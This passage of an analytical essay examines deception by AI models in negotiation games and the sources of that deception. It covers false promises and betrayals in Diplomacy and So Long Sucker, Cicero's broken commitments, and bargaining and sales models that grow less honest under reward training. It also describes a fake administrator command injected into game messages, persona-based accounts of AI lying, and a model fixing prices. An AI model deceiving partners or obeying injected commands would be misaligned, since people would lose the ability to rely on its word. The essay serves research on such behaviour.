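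A pacifist has some reason for not attacking other than not knowing how, so it should keep declining after somebody explains that attacks win and shows it how to write the orders. Mistral-Small did not keep declining. A fair test of Claude Opus 4 would put it on a board with a neighbour it could easily conquer, give it the third prompt, and see whether it still left the neighbour alone. Whether it attacked would not be enough to settle the question, because developers train chat models to follow instructions, and a forceful instruction might override a real disposition. "Pacifist" would still describe something about Claude if it needed much more forceful instructions than other models before it attacked.

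An earlier experiment changed the game's scoring instead. In Welfare Diplomacy, which Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues introduced in 2023, nobody wins by reaching 18 supply centres. Each year, a country earns a point for every centre it owns in excess of its number of military units, so one with five centres and two armies earns three points. Each player tries to maximise its own points, and all can do well by disarming together. Language models of that time, including GPT-4, achieved high total welfare, but an opponent that kept its armies could exploit them.

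Disarming is good play in Welfare Diplomacy if the neighbours disarm too, but it quickly loses a game of ordinary Diplomacy. Someone who saw only the moves might call the same model a pacifist in the first game and incompetent in the second. The models' peacefulness could have been a sensible response to Welfare Diplomacy's scoring, but their vulnerability suggests that they responded better to the scoring than to their opponents.

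### The tsar and the sultan

When a small model played Italy, Kimi-K2 bullied it and then invaded. Duffy and colleagues contrast this with a game in which Kimi-K2 played Turkey and o3 played Russia. In the fall of 1903, o3 demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire. Kimi-K2 could have defended itself but agreed. Russia then took Constantinople and moved on Ankara, and Kimi-K2 kept asking for cooperation as it lost its territory.

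By the fall of 1905, Turkey, played by Kimi-K2, had one fleet left, in Syria. Playing Russia, o3 wrote to the sultan as Tsar Nicholas and asked Turkey to disband the fleet, offering "an honourable exit" and a promise that nobody would pester it in future games. Kimi-K2 accepted and, as a final gesture, gave Russia intelligence about Italy's plans.

Duffy and colleagues say this suggests "sophisticated opponent modeling", though they also say the mechanism is unclear. Kimi-K2 did behave differently depending on its opponent, but the change did not serve its objective. It gave up a defensible city for a ceasefire that did not last, then helped the player who had beaten it. A strategic player might become more careful against a stronger rival, but it would not normally make those choices.

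The surrender may have more to do with the messages. A defeated sultan who accepts the tsar's terms with dignity is a familiar figure in human writing, and o3 had already written most of the scene. Models also yield to text that only sounds authoritative. In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues gave Turkey a fake administrator's command to include in its messages, which ordered the recipient to obey and reply "Yes, my liege." Mistral-Small played the other six powers and had no instructions on how to treat such commands. In 31% of attempts, a power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy, which the experiment counted as success.

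The two games cannot show why Kimi-K2 changed, because it had a different country, board and neighbours in each. The researchers' replay tool would allow a better comparison. Kimi-K2 could play the same Turkish position many times, with o3 writing Russia's messages in half of the replays and a weaker model writing them in the other half. If Kimi-K2 gave up Constantinople only when o3 wrote the messages, the next step would be to have the weaker model copy o3's threats word for word.

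The evidence that o3's friendships held it back is also weaker than it first appears. Duffy and colleagues rely on o3's lead over Kimi-K2 being statistically significant only in the games without messages, but that doesn't establish that messages changed the lead. Calculating from their reported p-values gives a lead 2.45 points larger without messages, with a standard error of roughly 2.8, so the difference could easily be chance. It would take many more games to learn whether exchanging messages hurts o3's results.

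### So Long Sucker

In January 2026, an independent developer tested four models on So Long Sucker, a game in which alliances have to end. John Nash and three other game theorists devised it in 1950. Four players each start with chips of their own colour. On a turn, a player starts a new pile or adds a chip to an existing one. When a chip lands on another of the same colour, the player who owns that colour captures the pile, removes one chip from the game and keeps the rest as prisoners. Players can use prisoners as chips or give them away. A player who has no chips on their turn is out unless somebody donates one, and the last player left wins. Players can make any deals, but nothing enforces them.

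The developer ran 162 games between Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B as a hobby project. The work was not peer reviewed, but the developer published the code and game records.

In its "alliance bank" tactic, Gemini offered to hold other players' chips for safekeeping and promised to donate them back once the board was clear. When it no longer needed the other players, it announced that the bank was closed and added "GG", for "good game".

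The results depended heavily on the length of the game. With three chips each, games lasted about 17 turns, and GPT-OSS won 67% to Gemini's 9%. With seven chips each, games lasted about 54 turns, and Gemini won 90% to GPT-OSS's 10%. The developer concluded that simple tests underestimate a model's ability to deceive. That may be right, but win rates don't measure deception directly, and longer games also favor a model that can keep track of the board. It would help to know how often Gemini won long games in which it never mentioned the bank.

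The developer also had four copies of Gemini play each other in 16 games. The bank no longer came up. Instead, the copies talked about a "rotation protocol" for taking turns fairly, which they mentioned 377 times, or about 24 times a game. Each seat won roughly a quarter of the games, but four equally good players would do that even if they cheated each other constantly, so the even results are not evidence of fair play.

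The missing bank is more interesting because the rules were the same but the opponents were different, and strategic behavior should change with the opponents. Gemini may have offered the bank only to players it judged gullible. But copies of one model also tend to write alike. If one proposed a rotation and the others echoed it, the phrase could have spread through the conversation without any of them assessing its opponents. A stronger test would mix Gemini with equally strong models that write differently.

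Players could also write private thoughts that the others did not see. The developer counted 107 cases in which the private text contradicted the public messages. In one, a model wrote privately that it would join Blue against Yellow and later betray Blue, but publicly told Yellow that the two of them could win by working together. Such a contradiction is better evidence of a lie than a broken promise alone, but it can be found only if the model writes down its thoughts. GPT-OSS never used the private channel in 146 games. The developer took this as a sign that GPT-OSS produced plausible talk without keeping track of the truth, but a model that leaves no private notes may still be planning.

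Another count, of 237 "gaslighting" phrases, is much less convincing. It adds up four expressions, including "Look at the board", "Obviously" and "You're hallucinating". "You're hallucinating" is gaslighting only if the other player was right, and it may be a fair comment when models misread the game. People who tried a public version, which used weaker models, complained that their opponents misread the board and claimed captures that had not happened.

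### Betrayal without lying

So Long Sucker has only one winner, so any surviving alliance must eventually break. But the game doesn't force players to lie, so their lies may still tell us something about the models. A player can abandon an ally without deceiving anyone. For example, it could offer to help another player this turn, promise nothing about the next, and point out that the deal suits them both. Everyone knows the alliance is temporary, so ending it need not contradict anything the player told its ally.

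Some experienced players disagree and say that to win you must enter at least one alliance you don't intend to keep, although I know of no proof of this. Players also compete for allies. If Blue can choose between a partner who promises to cooperate only for this turn and one who falsely promises to stay to the end, Blue may choose the liar. The rules would then reward lying in practice without requiring it.

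The rules did not require Gemini to set up its bank. Gemini could have asked for chips in exchange for immediate help, but it promised to give them back. Similarly, in Diplomacy, taking a neighbour's land is part of the game, but promising not to take it is optional. Researchers could measure how much lying helps a model win by letting it attack and change sides freely while forbidding it to make promises it does not intend to keep. If the model won just as often under that restriction, winning alone would not explain why it lied when the restriction was absent.

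## How training to win produces false promises

A system trained to win can learn to make false promises when they help it win, whether or not it has anything like a treacherous character. The clearest examples predate the chat models in AI Diplomacy. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers built three bargaining systems that misled or betrayed their partners, and published enough about the designs that readers can trace much of this behavior to particular parts.

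### Pretending to want the books

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook taught a small neural network to haggle over books, hats and balls. Two players divide five to seven items. The whole collection is worth 10 points to each player, but they value the items differently and can't see each other's values. If they fail to agree, both score nothing.

The network first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. This made it fluent but too willing to compromise, so the researchers added two methods to help it score more points. In reinforcement learning, the network negotiated against a fixed copy of the imitator and was rewarded for the points it scored. In planning, it drafted ten possible replies, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the reply with the highest expected score.

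Lewis and colleagues found many cases in which their models showed interest in an item that was worthless to them and later gave it up as if making a concession. In one negotiation, only the two hats were worth anything to the model, at 5 points each. It first offered the human the ball in return for everything else, including four books that were worth nothing to it. When the human refused, it asked for just the hats and ended with 10 points to the human's 6.

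The researchers wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". They reasoned that pure imitation is unlikely to produce a deceptive message, because the people in the data were generally honest, but that such a message may still earn a high score. That is plausible, but they did not report how often the models feigned interest or whether the imitator did it less. A large opening demand is also ordinary hard bargaining, and a network can learn that it raises its score without representing what the other player believes. In the example, the model never said that it valued the books, while the human said that the ball would not give them anything, when it was worth 2 points to them.

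The model also often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which shows more clearly how reward can put human language to a new use. Lewis and colleagues suggest that, in the human data, such messages usually came at the end of a negotiation and partners rarely haggled further. The model may therefore have learned that these words made its offers more likely to succeed.

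People found this frustrating and walked away more often. The imitator reached a deal in 76.5% of its negotiations with humans, while the model with both additions reached one in 57.2%. That model's practice partner had given in to repeated demands more readily than people did, so some of what the model learned worked only against that partner.

### Breaking agreements without a word

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) describes Diplomacy agents built at DeepMind that had no language, unlike the Facebook model, which used human sentences. The researchers started with agents that had learned no-press Diplomacy by imitating human moves and then by reinforcement learning, and gave them a way to propose formal contracts. A contract either set a peace between two players or listed both players' next moves in full. Agents that made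 contracts and always kept them won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not communicate.

The researchers then introduced agents that could break their contracts. A "Simple Deviator" accepts a contract and then chooses its moves as if it didn't exist. A "Conditional Deviator" assumes its partner will keep the contract, simulates the next turn, and picks whichever move does best. Both did better than the agents that kept their contracts, and the Conditional Deviator won two to three times as often.

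The Simple Deviator is much like a language model that writes friendly messages and then ignores them when choosing its orders. It has no plan to betray anyone, but it still wins more than honest agents do. Training that rewards only wins could therefore reinforce a disregard for promises that looks like deliberate betrayal.

Kramár and colleagues also built "Sanctioning Agents", which punish a partner that breaks a contract. For the rest of the game, they choose moves that raise their own chance of winning and lower the offender's. The researchers programmed this behavior rather than having the agents learn it. When most players were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional Deviators won less often than the Sanctioning Agents did.

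The last agent, the "Learned Deviator", keeps every contract until the immediate gain from a breach is large enough and the other players' power to retaliate is small enough. The researchers tuned these two thresholds to win as often as possible against six Sanctioning Agents. With the best settings for peace contracts, the agent honoured 99.8% of its agreements. In games where it broke one, which lasted about 101 turns, it waited until turn 82 on average. It won only 1.7% more often than the Sanctioning Agents.

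A human opponent might well describe the Learned Deviator as a patient traitor. Kramár and colleagues note that people sometimes also keep their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game. They suggest that Diplomacy itself may explain the similarity, because breaking a promise is most advantageous when the victim can no longer respond. The agent's moves originated in human play, but two tuned numbers determined when it broke its promises, so an agent can betray others much as a person would without having a human-like character.

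The result also shows that training to win does not necessarily produce frequent lies. With the same agents and the same game, whether breaking contracts gave an advantage depended largely on how the victims responded. But counting broken promises would make the Learned Deviator look almost perfectly honest, even though it kept its word only until a good moment to break it.

### How Cicero's plans changed after its promises

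*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, December 2022) presented Meta's Cicero, which finished in the top 10% of regular players in an online league. Cicero negotiated in ordinary English with people who did not know they were playing an AI.

Cicero's planner predicts what every player will do and chooses Cicero's orders. Its language model then writes messages to fit an "intent", meaning the orders Cicero plans to give and the orders it is trying to get the recipient to give. If Cicero is playing France and the planner orders its army in Burgundy to support Germany's attack on Belgium, the language model offers Germany that support.

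To teach the language model this connection, the team labelled messages from human games with the orders each one seemed to announce. Human players sometimes lie, so their actual orders would have made poor labels. The team instead used predictions from another model trained only on exchanges where the players seemed truthful.

When Cicero makes a promise about the current turn, the promise should match its plan at that moment. But the planner runs again every time Cicero sends or receives a message, and Cicero plays the latest plan. Suppose it has promised Germany support into Belgium from its army in Burgundy, and England then offers something better. The planner may now send that army elsewhere. Cicero would then break the promise minutes after making it, even though the promise was sincere at the time, at least in the sense that it matched the plan. The published design has no step that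 makes Cicero warn Germany.

Cicero could break its word in other ways. Before any filtering, experts judged about 93% of its messages consistent with its plan. In a separate test, a filter for contradictions caught 65% of them. For promises about later turns, the intended moves came from a model that predicted what a human would do, so the planner had never chosen them.

Another filter removed messages that would lower Cicero's expected result, such as one telling a neighbour which of its territories Cicero was about to attack. Cicero tended to be truthful about the orders it discussed, but this filter made it less likely to disclose hostile ones.

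### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues examined transcripts of Cicero's games, rejected that conclusion, and accused Cicero of premeditated deception.

In Park and colleagues' main example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to help England against anyone who moved there. After England accepted this promise, Cicero told Germany that the attack could begin. The researchers argue that Cicero cannot have just changed its mind, because it planned the betrayal before it made the promise.

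The order of events rules out the simplest innocent explanation, that Cicero made a sincere promise and later received a better offer. But Cicero's plan could have changed twice, first to defending England while the two were talking and then back to the attack. The promise may also have concerned a later turn, in which case the language model was working from a guess about human play. The intent behind the message to England would help settle this, since an intent that included the attack would make the charge of premeditation much stronger.

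The planner also considered only how conversation bore on the current turn's orders, not how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. This counts against the idea that Cicero deliberately built false friendships over many turns. But the filter for messages likely to hurt Cicero's position did estimate how other players would respond to each draft, so it could favour a reassuring message because of its effect on the recipient, even if nobody had designed Cicero to reassure its victims.

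Another of Park and colleagues' examples probably came from imitation rather than training to win. Cicero once went offline for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. A language model trained on messages between people could easily produce this false excuse. The planner's reinforcement learning did not include conversations, and the excuse did not concern any orders in the game.

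In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games between Cicero and people, who knew that at least one opponent was a bot. Cicero won 20 of them. A program compared the moves players committed to in their messages with their final orders. By this measure, 0.76% of Cicero's messages to humans contained broken commitments, compared with 1.2% of human messages to Cicero and 1.5% of messages between humans.

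Those rates make Cicero look more reliable than people, but it also wrote nearly twice as many messages per game. The program found 130 broken commitments in Cicero's 99 appearances and 98 in the humans' 69, so the averages per game were nearly the same, at about 1.3 for Cicero and 1.4 for a human.

The program was also wrong about half the time when it reported a broken commitment, and it missed about 29% of the real ones. It checked specific moves, so it could not detect a false offer of a general alliance. It may therefore have missed more betrayals by humans than by Cicero, since Cicero's messages dealt more with moves and less with building alliances. But it could also miss a long deception of the kind Park and colleagues describe.

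People marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans. Yet by their own account, they lied in 3.7% of their messages to Cicero and 0.6% of their messages to each other.

Cicero also probably won few of its games through deception. In 180 games in which copies of Cicero played each other, the most useful form of communication gained a player only 0.2 supply centres more than sending random messages from old games, a difference that could easily be chance. Playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 centres. Messages may matter more against people, but Cicero seems to have won mainly through its moves.

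On this evidence, Meta's description of Cicero as "largely honest" is defensible for promises about the current turn, but it omits how easily Cicero dropped them. Park and colleagues are right that Cicero's partners could not rely on those promises. Establishing their stronger claim, that Cicero planned its lies in advance, requires the record of its intents.

### How habit and gain combine

Cicero's planner did not have to choose between imitating people and winning. It predicted other players' orders with a formula that combines the two:

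probability of action a ∝ h(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Here h(a) is the human habit, the probability that a person would choose action a in that position after that conversation. Q(a) is the expected gain from the action, and λ is the weight on habit. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities that add up to 1, you calculate the right-hand side for every action and divide each result by the total.

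The formula follows from a simple trade-off. Suppose a player chooses its probabilities p(a) to make this as large as possible:

Σ p(a)Q(a) − λ Σ p(a) ln[p(a)/h(a)]

The first sum is the expected gain. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the player departs from human habit. At the best choice of p, shifting a little probability from one action to another brings no improvement, so ln[p(a)/h(a)] must equal Q(a)/λ plus the same constant for every action. Taking exponentials gives the formula.

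Suppose people in a certain position break a promise 10% of the time, and breaking it gains 1 point. With λ = 1, keeping the promise has a weight of 0.9, and breaking it has a weight of 0.1 × exp(1), or about 0.27. The chance of breaking it is therefore 0.27/(0.9 + 0.27), or about 23%. With λ = 0.3, the weight on breaking it rises to 0.1 × exp(1/0.3), or about 2.8, and the chance rises to 76%.

That 76% cannot be split into a part that comes from strategy and a part that comes from the human pattern, because imitation and optimisation act together in a single choice. If the model gained nothing by breaking the promise, the chance of breaking it would go back to 10%. If people broke such promises only 1% of the time, the same gain would give a chance of 22%. If people never broke them, the chance would be zero however large the gain.

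Cicero chose its own final orders by a related rule, taking the action with the highest value of Q(a) + λ ln h(a), with λ = 0.003. With the same habits of 90% for keeping the promise and 10% for breaking it, Cicero would break the promise for any gain above about 0.007 (0.003 × ln 9). That threshold is less than a hundredth of a win, if a win counts as 1.

Bakhtin and colleagues used larger values of λ to predict the other players' orders than to choose Cicero's own. They wanted conversation to shape Cicero's predictions, while leaving Cicero free to depart from the likely human choice when that choice was poor. As a result, Cicero's predictions of other players' orders followed the conversation more closely than its own orders did.

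Developers often use the same trade-off to train language models. They reward good answers and subtract a penalty, based on the KL divergence, for moving too far from the model they started with. The ideal result has the same form, where Q is the reward and h is the earlier model's habits, which come from earlier post-training as well as human text. Real training only approximates this result. But if a model occasionally makes false promises and they earn a higher reward, this training should make them more common.

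### Language models trained to sell and bargain

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether competition has this effect. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members who chose between them. The simpler training method taught the model to imitate the winning version and the reasoning that led to it. The other also taught it to predict what the audience thought of each version.

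After training, harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons, even though the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of a "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description never mentioned silicone. The training reinforced whichever pitch the audience preferred, whether or not its claims were true.

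The evidence for sales is weaker than El and Zou's summary suggests. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the detailed results show that these figures come from different training methods. The 14% is also a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. If they scored one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, that is about three more deceptive pitches, which could easily be chance. Qwen's misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but its simpler training barely increased sales, so it is hard to conclude that lying won the sales.

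The results for social media are clearer, but the two models changed in opposite directions. With the second training method, Qwen's rate of disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79%, as its posts became more popular. Llama's posts also became more popular, but its disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Competition can therefore increase falsehood but doesn't always, which is what we would expect from the formula if false posts win only in some cases.

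The simulated audience also had no way to check a claim or punish a liar later, unlike the Sanctioning Agents in Diplomacy. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) offers a closer comparison with negotiation. In it, language models bargain as buyers and sellers of cheap groceries, exchanging messages and offers for up to six rounds. The buyer has a secret limit on what it will pay, and the seller has a secret limit on what it will accept. In some games, one side also knows the other's limit.

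Before any extra training, five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, misled their partners. An LLM judge rated the better-informed side's honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true, and 2 means withholding information without lying. Every model averaged between 1.0 and 1.3.

This dishonesty did not get the models better deals. When one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 sold to another and only the seller knew both sides' limits, the seller got 29% of the available gain and the buyer got 70%. The better-informed side did worse with all five models, apparently because it gave in to its partner's ambitious offers. The models seem to have learned to bluff but not how to profit from it, which looks more like imitation than successful strategy.

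Miceli-Barone and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward agents for their bargaining profit. The agents got better deals and became less honest. When both sides were trained together, they became aggressive, the outcome favoured sellers instead of being an even split, and the total gain fell below that of the untrained agents. Any deal in this game produces the full gain, however the players divide it, so the loss must have come from failed negotiations. The Facebook model's harder bargaining also caused negotiations to fail.

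This is the most direct evidence here that training a modern language model to win at bargaining can make it less honest. The evidence relies on an LLM judge, and the scale combines lying with reluctance to share information. If the trained agents started with scores near 1, like the five models, a further drop would suggest that they told more outright lies rather than just withholding more information.

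Deceiving more does not always help. *Evolving Deception* (2026), a study of agents that bid against each other, compared prompts that explicitly allowed deception with prompts that did not mention it. Permission raised GPT-5's score on a measure of deception from 0.64 to 0.78 without improving its win rate. In games with several rounds, strong models without step-by-step reasoning won 80% of the time when the prompt did not mention deception and 66% when it allowed it. These agents had not yet gone through the study's self-improvement process. A prompt that merely permits lying does not teach a model which lies work, but training that rewards wins should favour those lies.

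### What developers have not said about their training

Other researchers now train language models on similar games. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes Qwen3 models that learn by playing against themselves. In one game, they trade resources without knowing how much the other player values them. In another, Don't Say It, each player tries to trick its opponent into saying a secret word. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains a buyer to haggle with a language-model seller and finds that the buyer's strategy passes through four phases. Both papers show that such training is practical, but they don't show what commercial developers do.

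OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish full lists of the tasks they use for reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot tell whether o3, Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro trained on Diplomacy, bargaining or hidden-role games before they played in public. If o3 did lie skilfully in June 2025, it may have practised on such games, or it may have learned to plan from other kinds of tasks and learned to lie from human text.

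Open models allow a better test because some developers release both the pretrained model and later versions. Researchers could give each version the same Diplomacy positions and conversations, then compare how often it breaks a promise when it would gain by doing so and when it wouldn't. A pretrained model may struggle to follow the harness's instructions, so they would first need to reduce the task to a choice between keeping the promise and breaking it. If the later version broke more promises than the pretrained model, but only when it gained from breaking them, post-training would be a likely source of the strategy.

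## How human text and character training shape a model's play

A model that has never practised a negotiation game could still make false promises, because it learned to write from text by people who make them. To continue a story about a broken treaty well, the model has to predict what a treacherous ally would say next. When a prompt casts the model as Turkey in 1901 in the game Diplomacy, it can treat the prompt as the start of a story and continue as one of the characters.

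### Playing a part

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, characterize a chatbot as playing roles. The prompt describes a character, and the model writes what such a character would plausibly say next. The training text contains a huge stock of characters and plots, so a conversation that resembles a love triangle can produce a rejected lover, and one in which someone threatens a computer can produce the rogue AI of science fiction.

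The comparison with an actor is imperfect, because an actor knows the part in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the game of Twenty Questions. A person chooses an object before answering questions about it, but a chatbot that claims to have chosen one normally hasn't. If a user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the new reply may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

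A promise in Diplomacy may work the same way. When a model playing France promises to support Germany into Belgium, the message could come from a loyal France or a treacherous one, and which one may not yet be settled. Researchers could keep the message fixed and generate France's orders 100 times. If the army in Burgundy supported Germany 55 times and moved to Munich 45 times, it would be hard to call the promise either sincere or a lie.

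Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot could commit itself to an object by recording it in a hidden monologue. The Diplomacy harness prompts the model to write a summary saying whether it intends to keep its agreements, which could similarly commit the model to that intention. The experiment should therefore generate the orders both with and without the summary.

In this account, a chatbot cannot literally deceive, because it does not literally believe or intend anything, but it can play a deceiver. Shanahan and colleagues suggest how to recognise one. A chatbot that is making things up will give widely varying answers when you regenerate them, while one that has learned a wrong fact will keep giving the same wrong answer. A chatbot playing a deceiver may be just as consistent in one conversation, but its answers will change with what the listener knows. For example, if it plays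 a dishonest car dealer, it will lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. A tester can detect this by playing both buyers and comparing the answers.

In Diplomacy, a researcher could ask a model playing France about the army in Burgundy, first as Germany and then as England. Contradictory answers would not be enough to show that the model was deceiving them, since a model that tries to please everybody also contradicts itself. The researcher would need to vary what each country already knew and see whether the model lied only when that country could not check the answer.

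Calling the lie role-play makes little difference to the victim, a point Shanahan and colleagues make about a user whom a chatbot tricks into sending real money. It also makes little difference to the formal test of deception, which defines belief and intention by behaviour, so a model that plays a liar well enough meets it. The role-play account mainly changes what an observer should expect next, because the model may stop lying when the scenario changes.

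Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models that had only been pretrained, and they said it was unclear how later training would affect their account. The models in AI Diplomacy had all been through extensive post-training.

### The Assistant behind the role

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a chat model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. In their view, a person who talks to Claude is mostly dealing with this character. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, therefore calls the Assistant a "privileged persona" rather than one passing role among many.

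Some of the evidence comes from cases where training a model on one task unexpectedly changes how it behaves elsewhere. When researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code without being asked, it also began to express a desire to harm people. The same training did not have this broad effect when the user's prompt explicitly asked for the flaws. Marks and colleagues explain that planting flaws unasked suggests a malicious character, while doing so on request suggests an obedient one. They compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising one for playing a bully in a school play.

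If they are right, training a model to bluff in a game whose rules plainly allow bluffing should make it a better player without making it much less honest elsewhere. Training that rewards false promises without making the rules clear would be riskier.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that the Assistant's preferences can show even when the model is writing another character's words. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a problem about dice, which Claude tends to prefer, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The text stopped just before the user reported the result, and Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained model from which Claude was developed usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

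The two accounts imply different behavior in Diplomacy. If the scene alone determines the character, different models should play Turkey's sultan in much the same way, and a single model should play differently when it moves to England. If the Assistant persists behind the role, a model should keep some of its habits whichever country it plays.

*ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role-play in simulated stories, gives some support to the second expectation. It compared the decisions a model made as an assigned character with those it made in the same story without the character's description. Over 2,824 decision points, the description called for something other than the model's default choice only about a quarter of the time. The share of decisions it changed ranged from 7% for Gemini to 18% for DeepSeek. One character, Isolde Varne, was described as putting her own supremacy above any moral restraint,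 but at a turning point in her story the model made the same reversal with or without that description.

However, the story remained after the description was removed, so part of the agreement may come from a plot that made one choice obvious. Separating the effect of the model's habits from that of the plot would require changing the story as well.

### Objections to the persona account

One objection is that the account can explain almost any result after the fact. A commenter in the online discussion of *the persona selection model* argued that most insecure code comes from careless programmers rather than malicious ones, so supporters could also have claimed success if training on such code had not produced a malicious model. A reply pointed out that the training examples contained flaws inserted for no apparent reason, and that malice only had to become more likely than before, not more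 likely than carelessness.

The reply also cited a model that, after training on outdated names for birds, answered as if it were living in the 19th century. The critic conceded that the alternative explanation fit this result less well, but still wanted predictions made in advance. Diplomacy would be a good test, since researchers could predict before each game how a given persona would treat its neighbours.

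Another commenter argued that heavy reinforcement learning breaks down the distinction between the Assistant and the model that simulates it. Marks and colleagues accept that more post-training could create goals that don't belong to any persona. Their impression is that the account still predicted behaviour equally well in 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they do not measure this.

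They also describe how a system could deceive without any of its characters lying. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics came up. Bob's denial would be honest, but the system would still mislead the user.

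The Diplomacy harness may encourage a similar switch, because it requests messages and orders separately. The model might promise support when writing to the German chancellor as a courteous diplomat, then take Munich when writing orders as a general, without either character having lied. If so, asking for the message and the orders in a single response should reduce the number of broken promises. A model that lies to win should still break promises when it writes both together.

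### R1's threat

"Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight" combines the board game with a style unrelated to it. The Black Sea is a sensible subject for an opening message, because Russia and Turkey both start with a fleet next to it and often compete for it. The rest of the threat could not come true, because no fleet starts in the Black Sea, a turn represents months rather than a night, and a fleet that loses a battle usually retreats. R1 could at most have moved a fleet there or blocked another player's fleet from entering.

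The location therefore follows from the game, while the burning and the deadline probably come from the way people write about war. But a model could also use dramatic language because it frightens opponents. The water-company version of Diplomacy, which has a neutral story and the same payoffs, would help distinguish these two explanations. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) uses a related design, placing the same personality descriptions in different stories.

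The comparison should include other models in the same role. Suppose, with invented numbers, that R1 opens with a threat in 40% of war games and 10% of water games, while another model does so in 15% and 5%. The war story would raise R1's rate by 30 percentage points and the other model's by 10. Most of R1's threats would depend on the role, but its stronger response to that role would be a characteristic of R1 itself.

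Researchers should count attacks as well as threats. If the water company wrote politely but seized just as many reservoirs, the war story would have changed R1's language but not its strategy. Some evidence from other settings suggests that style changes more easily than substance. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compares characters built on the same system that differ only in their written personas. Their tone, framing and humour differed sharply, but their factual accuracy was similar. The persona did affect how complete their answers were, which could matter more in Diplomacy, where a player can mislead an ally by leaving something out.

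### What developers train for

Character training usually starts from a written description of how the model should behave. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* traces the practice through Anthropic's 2022 work. In one project that year, the company trained a model to be helpful and harmless but did not focus explicitly on honesty. In another, it gave a model a constitution, a list of principles that included truthfulness. The model used the list to criticise and revise its own answers and to generate further training data.

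Later documents are much longer and cover cases closer to Diplomacy. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution sets a high standard of honesty for Claude's sincere statements, but it does not count false statements as lies when they are part of role-play that a user has set up. Under it, Claude should also be honest and considerate towards the other side when negotiating for someone. In the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should likewise not mislead users by default, but instructions can override this.

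Under Anthropic's constitution, Diplomacy could count as either role-play or negotiation on somebody's behalf. Claude can lie as Austria without departing from the constitution if the game is role-play, but it should keep to the truth if it is negotiating for someone. Researchers could test which reading governs Claude's play by giving it the same position, moves and payoffs under two descriptions. One would call it a game in which everyone has agreed to allow bluffing, and the other would have Claude represent a client. If Claude broke promises at different rates under the two descriptions, that would suggest that the constitution's distinction had carried over into its conduct.

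Training a model on descriptions of a behaviour can lead it to behave that way. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment that trained a model on many statements that an AI called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no demonstrations. They see Claude's constitution partly as an attempt to create a new kind of character for the model to draw on. A model that has learned that Claude keeps its word might therefore keep its word in a game its developers never considered.

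Character training could have produced Claude Opus 4's reported refusal to betray anyone, but the 2026 constitution cannot establish that it did, because it was published seven months after the games. The refusal could also come from warmth. Anthropic trains Claude to respond warmly to users, according to the short version of its essay *The persona selection model*. A warm model might stay loyal to Germany to avoid conflict rather than to keep a promise. Researchers could test this by placing Claude next to a neighbour to whom it had promised nothing. A model that was only keeping its promises could attack, but one that avoids conflict would still hold back.

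Character training does not guarantee honesty in a competitive setting. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations when asked to maximise profits in a simulated business. The instruction may have outweighed the trained character, or the model may have treated the simulation as a role.

None of this supports the claim in Lacort and Alfaro's article that models reflect the culture of the companies that made them. In character training, a written principle guides which answers are rewarded, and those rewards shape the model's conduct. Researchers can test each of these steps, but there is no such route from "the ruthless efficiency of Silicon Valley" to a model's conduct. If company culture determined how models behave, models from the same company should also behave alike, but in the original version of the Four Bridges game, OpenAI's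 GPT-5.6 Terra deceived the other agents in 6% of games and GPT-5.6 Sol in 90%.

### How models and people write to their allies

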